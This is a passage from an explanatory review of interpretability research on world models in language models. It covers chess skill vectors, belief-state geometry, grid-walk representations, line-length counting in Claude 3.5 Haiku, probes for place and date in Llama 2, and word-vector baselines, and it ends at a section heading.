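To intervene on the model, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added or subtracted the resulting vector during play. The table gives the scores against Stockfish's lowest level, each over 5,000 games.

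| Model and starting position | No intervention | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large gains after random moves suggest that the model had been playing below its ability. It predicts what the players would do, and players who open with random moves look like beginners. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. That figure alone is weak evidence, since the probe was trained only on human games, but the effect of the vector supports the same conclusion. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret, because many disturbances would make a model play worse. Karvonen limited this problem by keeping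 the rate of legal moves above 98%.

### The best predictor of a hidden process

A player's skill is a hidden variable, and a good predictor has to keep estimating it from the moves. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of inference in its simplest form, using hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a few hidden states, moves between them at random, and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens should keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

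Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each token x, the matrix T^(x) contains in row i and column j the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of having emitted x and ended in each state, and the denominator rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

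One of their example processes generates a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It is in state S₀, S₁ or S_R when it is about to generate the 0, the 1 or the random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point assigns these states, in that order, the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, the process was in either S₀ or S_R, since S₁ always emits 1. The probability that it was in S₀ and emitted 0 is 1/3, and it would now be in S₁. The probability that it was in S_R and emitted 0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and it would now be in S₀. This gives (1/6, 1/3, 0) for the current state, and dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next token is 1, only S₁ could have emitted it, so the process must now be in S_R.

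Some beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but not for the one after it.

| Tokens seen | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, probability of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A predictor that merged these three situations would predict the next token just as well, but it could no longer predict the token after that correctly. Shai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to merge two histories only if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future. In a game such as Othello, future moves depend on the board and not on the order of the moves that produced it, so by this principle the network should represent the board.

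### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and 64 numbers in the hidden state on two harder processes. They then fitted a linear map with an offset from activations a to the correct beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The map recovered this fractal from the last layer's activations. It also worked when Shai and colleagues fitted it on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the map's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map can't create the fractal from arbitrary activations.

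In Mess3, however, beliefs that lie far apart also give different predictions for the next token, so a network that represented only next-token probabilities would show a similar pattern. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 possible belief states give the same next-token prediction, so it can be used to test whether a network represents more than next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network evidently kept information about tokens beyond the next one.

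For this second process, the map recovered the full pattern only from the activations of all the layers together. The last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, which would explain why they are missing there. But an attention head reads only one layer's hidden state, so the result doesn't show that the network ever has the complete belief available in one place. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network performs anything like a Bayesian update.

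In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues added interventions and used ordinary language models. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then intervened on the part of the hidden state identified by the probe. Predictions stayed about as good as before unless the inserted belief was unrelated, in which case they became much worse. Because the researchers had selected processes that the models predict well, the study describes a model's internal state when prediction succeeds but does not measure how often it succeeds.

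Natural text has no known hidden process to compare a model's representations with, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. While a language model wrote text, Jerpelea steered it at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one either stayed the same, with 95% probability, or changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the probability of each direction being active with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces each direction left in the text, and only a small part from learning the ring.

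The ring was clearer in the model's arrangement of the states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each state, using only text before the first change of direction so that neighbouring states could not affect the averages. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages. The correct order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, but in the controls it did not fit unusually well. Since the directions were unrelated, the arrangement must come from which states follow one another.

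There is less evidence from large models on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs would. Prediction and intervention both supported this interpretation in only one group. The shape alone is not enough to show that a model represents beliefs, because features that each cover a different range of one variable can produce it without encoding any probabilities.

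### Walks on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares several prediction tasks in the same small world. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, (0, 0), and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In the first variant, it has to return to the start. In the second, it has to end four squares to the left or right of the start. In the third, it has to return to the start without entering four blocked squares, at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0). The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on the first eight steps of these walks.

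The walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t, are enough to predict the rest of the walk as well as possible. The next step alone requires less information. In the first variant, with τ = 20 − t steps left, its probability is

P = ¼ (1 − u Δu/τ)(1 − v Δv/τ)

where u = x + y, v = x − y, and Δu and Δv are the changes that the step makes to them, each 1 or −1. At (2, 0) after six steps, u and v are both 2 and τ is 14. A step left lowers both and has probability ¼ × (8/7)² ≈ 33%. A step right has probability ¼ × (6/7)² ≈ 18%, and up and down have about 24% each. At the centre, every step has probability 25% whatever the time, although the later steps do depend on how many remain.

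A network might therefore represent the coordinates of the world or only the quantities that determine the next step. The transformers represented both, at different depths. After the attention heads, three numbers (x/t, y/t and log t) accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the average activations. At any given time t, this layout is a copy of the grid, and the copy shrinks as t grows.

The division by t arises because the head attends nearly equally to all the steps so far and averages their vectors, in which left is opposite right and up is opposite down. After right, right, up and left, the horizontal average is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1/4 and the vertical average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/4. This is the true position, (1, 1), divided by 4. The average discards the order of the steps, but the rest of the walk doesn't depend on that order.

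The MLP then reshapes the grid to suit the next step. In one-layer models with a single head of the largest size tested, the R² for reading the three coordinates fell from 0.97 to 0.78 on the first variant, and from 0.84 to 0.08 on the one with blocked squares. The similarity between the activations of networks trained on these two variants, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, also fell from 0.82 before the MLP to 0.43 after it.

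The blocked squares also allow a test like the one with the three-bit sequences. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability, but its later options differ. After attention, the networks still represented the three positions differently. This is consistent with the idea that they preserve whatever matters for the whole future, but the distinction can't improve later predictions, because a one-layer transformer computes those from the original steps and not from this earlier state.

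A more likely reason is that the same attention head runs at every point in the walk and produces the coordinates whether or not they are needed. The study also attributes the extra detail to the architecture, since averaging recovers the position with little computation. Rofin and colleagues found the same effect of shared weights in Othello-GPT.

Recurrent networks carry only their hidden state from one token to the next, so they do have to keep these positions apart for later predictions. The researchers trained 60 of them, and nearly all predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes could read the coordinates from their hidden states, but the coordinates accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variation in those states and were mixed with other information. The task determines what information a good predictor needs, but the grid-like layout also depends on the architecture.

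### Counting characters along a curve

The grid coordinates vary along straight directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curved representation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with a fixed line width, as in many emails and source files. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The input doesn't provide any of this directly, because tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. Haiku still adapted to widths from 15 to 150 characters by about the third line.

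Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe after an early layer could still predict the count, with an R² of 0.985, because the curve advances steadily in one direction while bending in others.

To test whether the model uses the curve, researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42, and added the average for another count. Making this swap in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing these dimensions did much more harm when the next token was a line break. Later, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed a helix-shaped part of a character-count representation. The error grew with line width, but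 the removal had little effect on narrower lines, so a model may have other information to rely on there.

The curve helps the model compare two numbers. An attention head computes an attention score by applying a linear map to each of two vectors and taking the dot product of the results. If the count i and the line width k were each represented by a single number, the score would depend on their product. That product is 2,250 for i = 45 and k = 50, when five characters remain, and 4,500 for i = 45 and k = 100, when 55 remain. No threshold on the product can detect the end of a line.

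Now place each number on a circle, 3° apart. A linear map can rotate the circle, so the head can turn the point for the count forward by five characters. The product with the point for the width is then

cos(3° × (k − i − 5))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whatever the width. It falls to 0.71 with 20 remaining and 0.26 with 30. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work much like this, but on a more complicated curve. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

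The extra dimensions also help to distinguish neighbouring counts. On a straight line, 150 clearly separated points would need very large activations at one end, but a winding curve can fit them into a small space. The model's precision is still limited, and probes that classified the count were typically off by about five characters.

These results qualify the linear picture but do not refute it. The character count lies along a curve in a small linear subspace, and the heads process it with linear maps. Because the path is curved, no single direction corresponds to "more characters", and adding a fixed vector would soon move the state off the curve.

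The mechanism can also go wrong. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where the count may have to restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into an ordinary prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to it, which disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. The representation therefore depends on cues that were reliable in training, even where they no longer indicate line length.

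### Separate early, merged late

Haiku also shows that a model can distinguish two situations in one layer and treat them alike in another. A line with 45 of 50 characters and a line with 95 of 100 have different counts and widths, but both have room for five more characters. The early layers represent the two counts separately. The heads that detect the end of a line then respond to the number of characters left, which is the only property of the line that affects whether the next word fits.

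The other cases fit this pattern to varying degrees. The grid networks represent the walker's position before they convert it into probabilities for the next step, and the network trained on three-bit sequences loses distinctions between beliefs by its last layer. In Karvonen's chess models, probes recover the board best at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model, but they recover skill best at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and possible moves first, and that its estimate of skill then influences which move it selects. The right prediction for a given board depends on the player's strength, so the skill estimate is useful through the last layer.

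*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested merging directly in models trained on a board game. The researchers applied the models to new tasks whose answers depend only on the board, then compared their predictions for different boards. Every model's predictions were more alike for two boards that allowed the same next moves than for two that did not. Boards with the same next moves can still lead to different games, so grouping them discards information that a perfect predictor would need. The whole-future principle of Shai and colleagues describes what an ideal predictor must preserve, but the distinctions that a trained model carries over to a new task can be closer to those it needs to predict the next token.

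## Places and dates inside Llama-2, and what word statistics already contain

Ordinary text has no known hidden state to compare with a network's activations, but many of the places and people it mentions have fixed positions in space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map and a timeline from language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). A city's location doesn't change as a text continues, so their test concerns stored facts rather than a state that the model must keep updating, as it must in Othello.

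### A probe for latitude, longitude and year

They compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates.

| List | Number of names | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra |
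| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's *It* |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | A headline about pilgrims arriving in Mecca |

The world list comes from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and contains only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the base versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through six smaller Pythia models. They stored the hidden state at the last token of the name, where the model has access to the whole name, and did this for each layer. The states of n names form a matrix A with n rows, and a matrix Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The probe is a ridge regression:

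Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. For new names, the probe predicts Ŷ = AŴ. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and negative for a probe that does worse than that. The table gives R² on names that were not in the probe's training data, for a layer 60% of the way through each model.

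| Model | World | United States | New York City | Year of death | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2, probably because they were trained on far less text (300 billion tokens against 2 trillion). New York was the hardest list, as one would expect, since most of its bridges and schools are obscure.

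Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world list through many smaller models of several designs. Probes recovered a rough map from even tiny models, and accuracy again improved with size. Larger models have longer hidden states, which could itself raise a probe's accuracy. To check for this, they joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. But a copy adds no new directions for the probe to use, so this check is weak. In a better, later test, reducing the states of Llama 2 7B to 300 dimensions lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

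Accuracy also varies by region. In the Pythia models, Godey and colleagues found large errors for places in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were smaller for places in countries whose names occur often in the training text, although this correlation was mild. Larger models made smaller errors on every continent, but the relative differences between countries grew.

### Changed prompts and held-out regions

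Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden neurons hardly improved on the linear ones. For Llama 2 70B, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926 on the world list and fell from 0.359 to 0.312 on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent places and dates linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

They then put different text before the names. Asking for the place's latitude and longitude barely changed the probe's accuracy, which suggests that the model retrieves the location whether or not the prompt asks for it. Adding ten random tokens lowered accuracy by a surprising amount, and writing the names in capitals lowered it somewhat less. For headlines, accuracy improved when the probe read the hidden state at a full stop added after the headline, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

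Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own result. A model might have a separate direction for each country and no representation of space. The probe could then weight each direction by the latitude of that country's centre. This would place every city near the middle of the right country, even though the map existed only in the probe.

To test this, they trained probes on data that left out one whole country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year. They scored each name by its proximity error, which is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions score 0.5.

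| Llama 2 70B | World | United States | New York City | Year of death | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block included in training | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.262 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Block held out | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |

The error on the world list more than doubles but stays far below 0.5. The error on dates hardly changes, but this test is easier because the probe can interpolate most missing centuries from those on either side. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the missing countries, the probe put them in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of group labels could produce the same result. For instance, a direction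 for "Scandinavian" would help the probe place Norway even if its training data included no Norwegian cities.

Another test left out one type of name at a time, such as natural landmarks or buildings. On the world list, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the same directions seem to work for different kinds of place. The main exception was songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

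### Neurons for space and time

A probe may combine several simpler features that the model never combines itself. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found neurons that individually predict a place's location or an item's date fairly well. Since no one trained these neurons to do so, the structure can't come entirely from the probe.

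"Language Models Represent Space and Time" describes an experiment on a single neuron in Llama 2 7B that has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Each prompt named a famous song, film or book and its creator, then ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. Fixing the neuron's activation at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

In another experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero and searched Wikipedia text for the predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, these included the word "Europe" in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. For another, most were codes for types of climate. For one time neuron, most were the first words of song and album titles from the early 1990s, which suggests that the neuron does more than encode a date. Each list contains only the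 ten worst cases, so it shows where a neuron matters most but not how much the model relies on location or time in general.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They don't claim that the models have a dynamic causal world model, but they conjecture that these representations are part of one.

### Editing a location or a birth year

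The neuron experiments test only a few neurons, so they don't show whether the map as a whole influences what a model writes. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this on two smaller models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa-v2, a relative of BERT, with 1.5 billion. Nonlinear probes worked clearly better than linear ones in these models, unlike in Llama 2. The researchers used gradient descent, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello board, to edit the models' hidden states so that a probe decoded a different location.

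The researchers first trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited an earlier layer. Moving the decoded location closer to the true one made the classifier more accurate, moving it away made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. But moving it closer supplies correct information from outside, so some improvement is unsurprising. In a more specific test, they moved Tokyo's decoded location to Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as the hypothesis predicts, but not by enough to change the answer. The classifier was also not part of the language model.

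Their other experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and continued "is located in the country of", and the researchers edited the state at the end of the city's name after layer 12. Sharpening the location information in that state raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while blurring it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, almost to zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest the model was already close to its best possible performance, so better coordinates could not help much. But if a fall of 50 points brought accuracy almost to zero, the model had been getting only about half the answers right. If it derived countries from coordinates, exact coordinates should have corrected many of its errors. The large drop is also ambiguous, because repeated steps away from the right location may produce a state unlike any the model normally computes. The researchers compared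 the edit with random noise for the classifier but report no such comparison for the model's own predictions. Their results show that the edited directions affect those predictions, but not that the model uses an internal map to make them.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They looked for directions along which the hidden state at each name varied with the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Seven directions predicted the answers with an R² of 0.91. Small sets of directions also predicted year of death, population, latitude and longitude well, but elevation poorly (R² of 0.43).

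They then changed the hidden states of new names along one direction at a time. When asked for Karl Popper's birth year, the unedited model correctly answers 1902. Along one direction, progressively stronger edits moved the answer forward to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012, and edits the other way moved it back to 1882 and 1880. The answers are ordered as the hypothesis predicts, although they jump between years. Edits along another direction had less regular effects. Negative edits gave 1887 and 1882, then 1619, then 1888 and 1815.

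Edits along the population direction moved the model's answer for Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The direction clearly encodes something like "larger", but such edits show little about how precisely the model represents a quantity. Heinzerling and Inui still give better evidence than Chen and colleagues that the model uses what it encodes, because their edits move its answers to new values in the predicted order rather than only making them worse.

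### The same probes on word vectors

These results don't show what kind of information the probes use. Places in the same region share languages, institutions and weather, so writers use similar words when they mention them. A model that had learned only which words go together would represent those places similarly, and a probe could turn the similarities into coordinates.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much this explanation accounts for by running the same probes on static word embeddings. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. For example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, so no network processed the name.

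Three widely used sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates on the world list and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death on the historical figures. Fixed associations between words therefore account for about half of the variation in each.

Barenholtz also searched for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in a given direction. The words for eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places included the names of American universities such as Purdue. The words for southern places included "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words is an explicit description of position, but a place name's similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

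Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name or identify a person from a combination of common words. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. That vector reflects the words around links to the article and which other articles it is connected to by links. The table compares the representations on names that have such a vector. The correlations measure how well the predictions order places within the same country.

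| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 and 0.55 | 0.07 and 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 and 0.66 | 0.13 and 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.25 and 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
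| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 0.21 and 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.36 and 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia at predicting coordinates and come within 0.02 of Llama 2 at predicting year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world, and they took the accuracy of their probes as evidence for the second. Static vectors count as superficial statistics here, so their success greatly weakens this argument.

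The article vectors, however, have two advantages over the language models. They start from the correct identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the world list. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the identity is known, not as a fair comparison.

Predictions with the same R² can also differ in their typical error. Pythia's median error is less than half that of the article vectors, although their R² is the same. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones weigh heavily. Pythia evidently places most names fairly well and some very badly, while the article vectors are moderately wrong about most of them. Llama 2 is better on both measures, and half of its predictions fall within 758 km of the true location.

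Most of this advantage arises inside the network. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's input vectors over the tokens of a name, a probe reached only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A probe on the model's best layer reached 0.88 for both. Only this gain over the input vectors counts towards a learned world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it.

Other results suggest that Llama and the static vectors nevertheless have much in common. Barenholtz used the averaged word vectors to predict Llama's activations, then removed the predictable part. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but the probe's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing an equally large random part hardly changed the R².

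### What it is worth to know the country

Barenholtz argues that the advantage of language models lies mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. To see why this can produce a high R², take three cities at latitudes 5, 10 and 15 in one country and three at 45, 50 and 55 in another. The overall average is 30, and the squared distances from it add up to

25² + 20² + 15² + 15² + 20² + 25² = 2,500

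A probe that uses only the country predicts 10 for every city in the first country and 50 for every city in the second. Its squared errors are 25, 0 and 25 in each country, 100 in total, so R² = 1 − 100/2,500 = 0.96, even though its predictions don't show which cities within a country are farther north.

| Predictions for the six cities | R² | Order within each country |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 and 50, 50, 50 | 0.96 | None |
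| 15, 10, 5 and 55, 50, 45 | 0.84 | Reversed |
| 15, 20, 25 and 55, 60, 65 | 0.76 | Perfect |

The last row is the best map of each country, but it gets the lowest score because it shifts everything ten degrees north.

The real world list behaves much like this example. Predicting each place's position as the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's score. When Barenholtz replaced Llama's prediction for each place with its average prediction for that place's country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Within countries, Llama's predictions were only weakly correlated with the true positions (see the earlier table), but they were clearly better than those of the averaged word vectors.

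The same analysis of the historical figures is less informative. Knowing the century gives an R² of almost exactly 1, and within centuries no representation had a correlation above 0.14. But even a real timeline would do badly on this test if it were blurred. Suppose that a probe reads each person's true year plus a random error that is equally large in every century. If w is the share of the total variation that lies within centuries, the expected correlation within centuries is

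r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

On the full list, w is 0.004 and Llama's R² is 0.78, so the formula gives r = 0.12, the same value Barenholtz measured. It gives 0.10 for Pythia, which also matches the measured value, and 0.06 for GloVe, where the measured value was 0.05. A blurred timeline would therefore produce correlations about this weak, so the weak ordering within centuries is not evidence against one.

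For places, the calculation supports Barenholtz. It predicts that if Llama had an evenly blurred map, the correlations within countries would be about 0.48 for latitude and 0.43 for longitude. The measured values on the full list were 0.35 and 0.23, so country membership seems to account for a disproportionate share of the probe's success.

But Llama's activations contain more information about where places are within each country than the probe recovers. The probe is trained to minimise total error, which comes mostly from differences between countries, and finer information does little to reduce it. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe couldn't predict absolute coordinates, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still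 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the activations shared with averaged word vectors. Neither country labels nor the linear structure of those word vectors can explain these remaining correlations.

### A missing continent

Leaving out a whole continent is a harder test than leaving out a country. Barenholtz trained the probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each continent. Every representation did worse than predicting the average position. R² for Llama 2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. When the Americas were left out of training, Llama 2's median error in longitude was over 150 degrees.

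Language models did slightly better on missing periods, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors had negative scores. But none of the representations generalised well, so the probes seem to depend on having seen examples from each region or period. This also limits the earlier finding that probes placed missing countries in roughly the right direction, since the probes in that test had usually seen neighbouring countries.

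Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a map. The study left out four of the six lists and tested no model larger than Llama 2 7B, and a larger one might generalise better. More importantly, comparing representations can't show whether a model uses what it represents, so the results don't bear on the time neuron or on the edits to Karl Popper's birth year. They do remove much of the support that the probes' accuracy had seemed to give the idea of a map.

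### Why word counts contain a map

Word statistics contain information about geography. According to Godey and colleagues, Louwerse and Benesh showed in 2012 that one can predict the positions of places in Middle-earth from how often their names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of such results.

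Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word. Word embedding methods in effect learn from the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

An entry M_ij is positive if words i and j occur together more often than chance would predict. If they do so 50% more often, M_ij = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the learned vectors consist of the main eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words that M only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.

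The theory assumes that for words such as months, years or places, M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. Take three towns A, B and C in a row, with a value of 1 for each town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two ends:

M = [[1, 0.5, 0.25], [0.5, 1, 0.5], [0.25, 0.5, 1]]

Multiplying M by the pattern (1, 0, −1) gives (0.75, 0, −0.75), so this pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75. It assigns 1 to A, 0 to B and −1 to C, which are their positions along the road. It is also the strongest pattern once we subtract the average of the three vectors. A method that only counts which names occur together therefore learns a coordinate, even though no text states one.

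With more points, the patterns become waves along the line, and slowly varying waves have larger eigenvalues than rapid ones. For a line on which M falls off exponentially with distance, the amplitude of a wave with frequency k_n is

a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ² k_n²) )

where σ is the distance over which the association fades. The slow waves trace out the broad shape, and the faster ones add ripples like those in the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear probe can reconstruct the coordinate by adding up waves. Karkada and colleagues show, for an idealised wrapping grid, that its squared error shrinks at least as fast as about 1/r with r components on a line and 1/√r on a map.

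This might also explain the failure on missing continents. A sum of waves can match longitude well over one part of the map without matching it elsewhere. Karkada and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The researchers compared the theory with vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal states of Google's open language model Gemma 2 2B. As predicted, the months form a circle and the years an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. For the 48 contiguous US states, they built a model in which associations depend only on the distance between the states' centres. Its main patterns vary slowly across the map and resemble those in the word vectors and in Gemma. The match is qualitative, and they had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name has two tokens.

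The structure also doesn't depend on the names occurring together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often the months appear near one another, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and these words fix the positions of the months indirectly. The researchers expect the same of geography, where Barenholtz's British spellings and American universities would help fix the positions of places.

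The assumption that only distance matters is doubtful for the world as a whole, though. In Barenholtz's data, national borders matter a great deal, since places in one country share vocabulary that places just across the border may lack. This effect can't appear in data on the US states, which all lie within one country. The theory also concerns fixed word vectors, while a language model adjusts its vectors to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's later layers move the word's vector towards its place on the circle, which the theory doesn't explain.

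A map that comes from word counts can still be accurate. People travel, trade and fight between nearby places, so the names of those places occur together in text, and word statistics therefore contain real information about distance. To distinguish a map from these associations, Barenholtz proposes testing names in descriptions that contradict the associations, for example a text that locates a place somewhere other than where its name and usual neighbours suggest. A model that relied only on associations from training would then put the place in the wrong location.

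## Structures that exist only in the prompt

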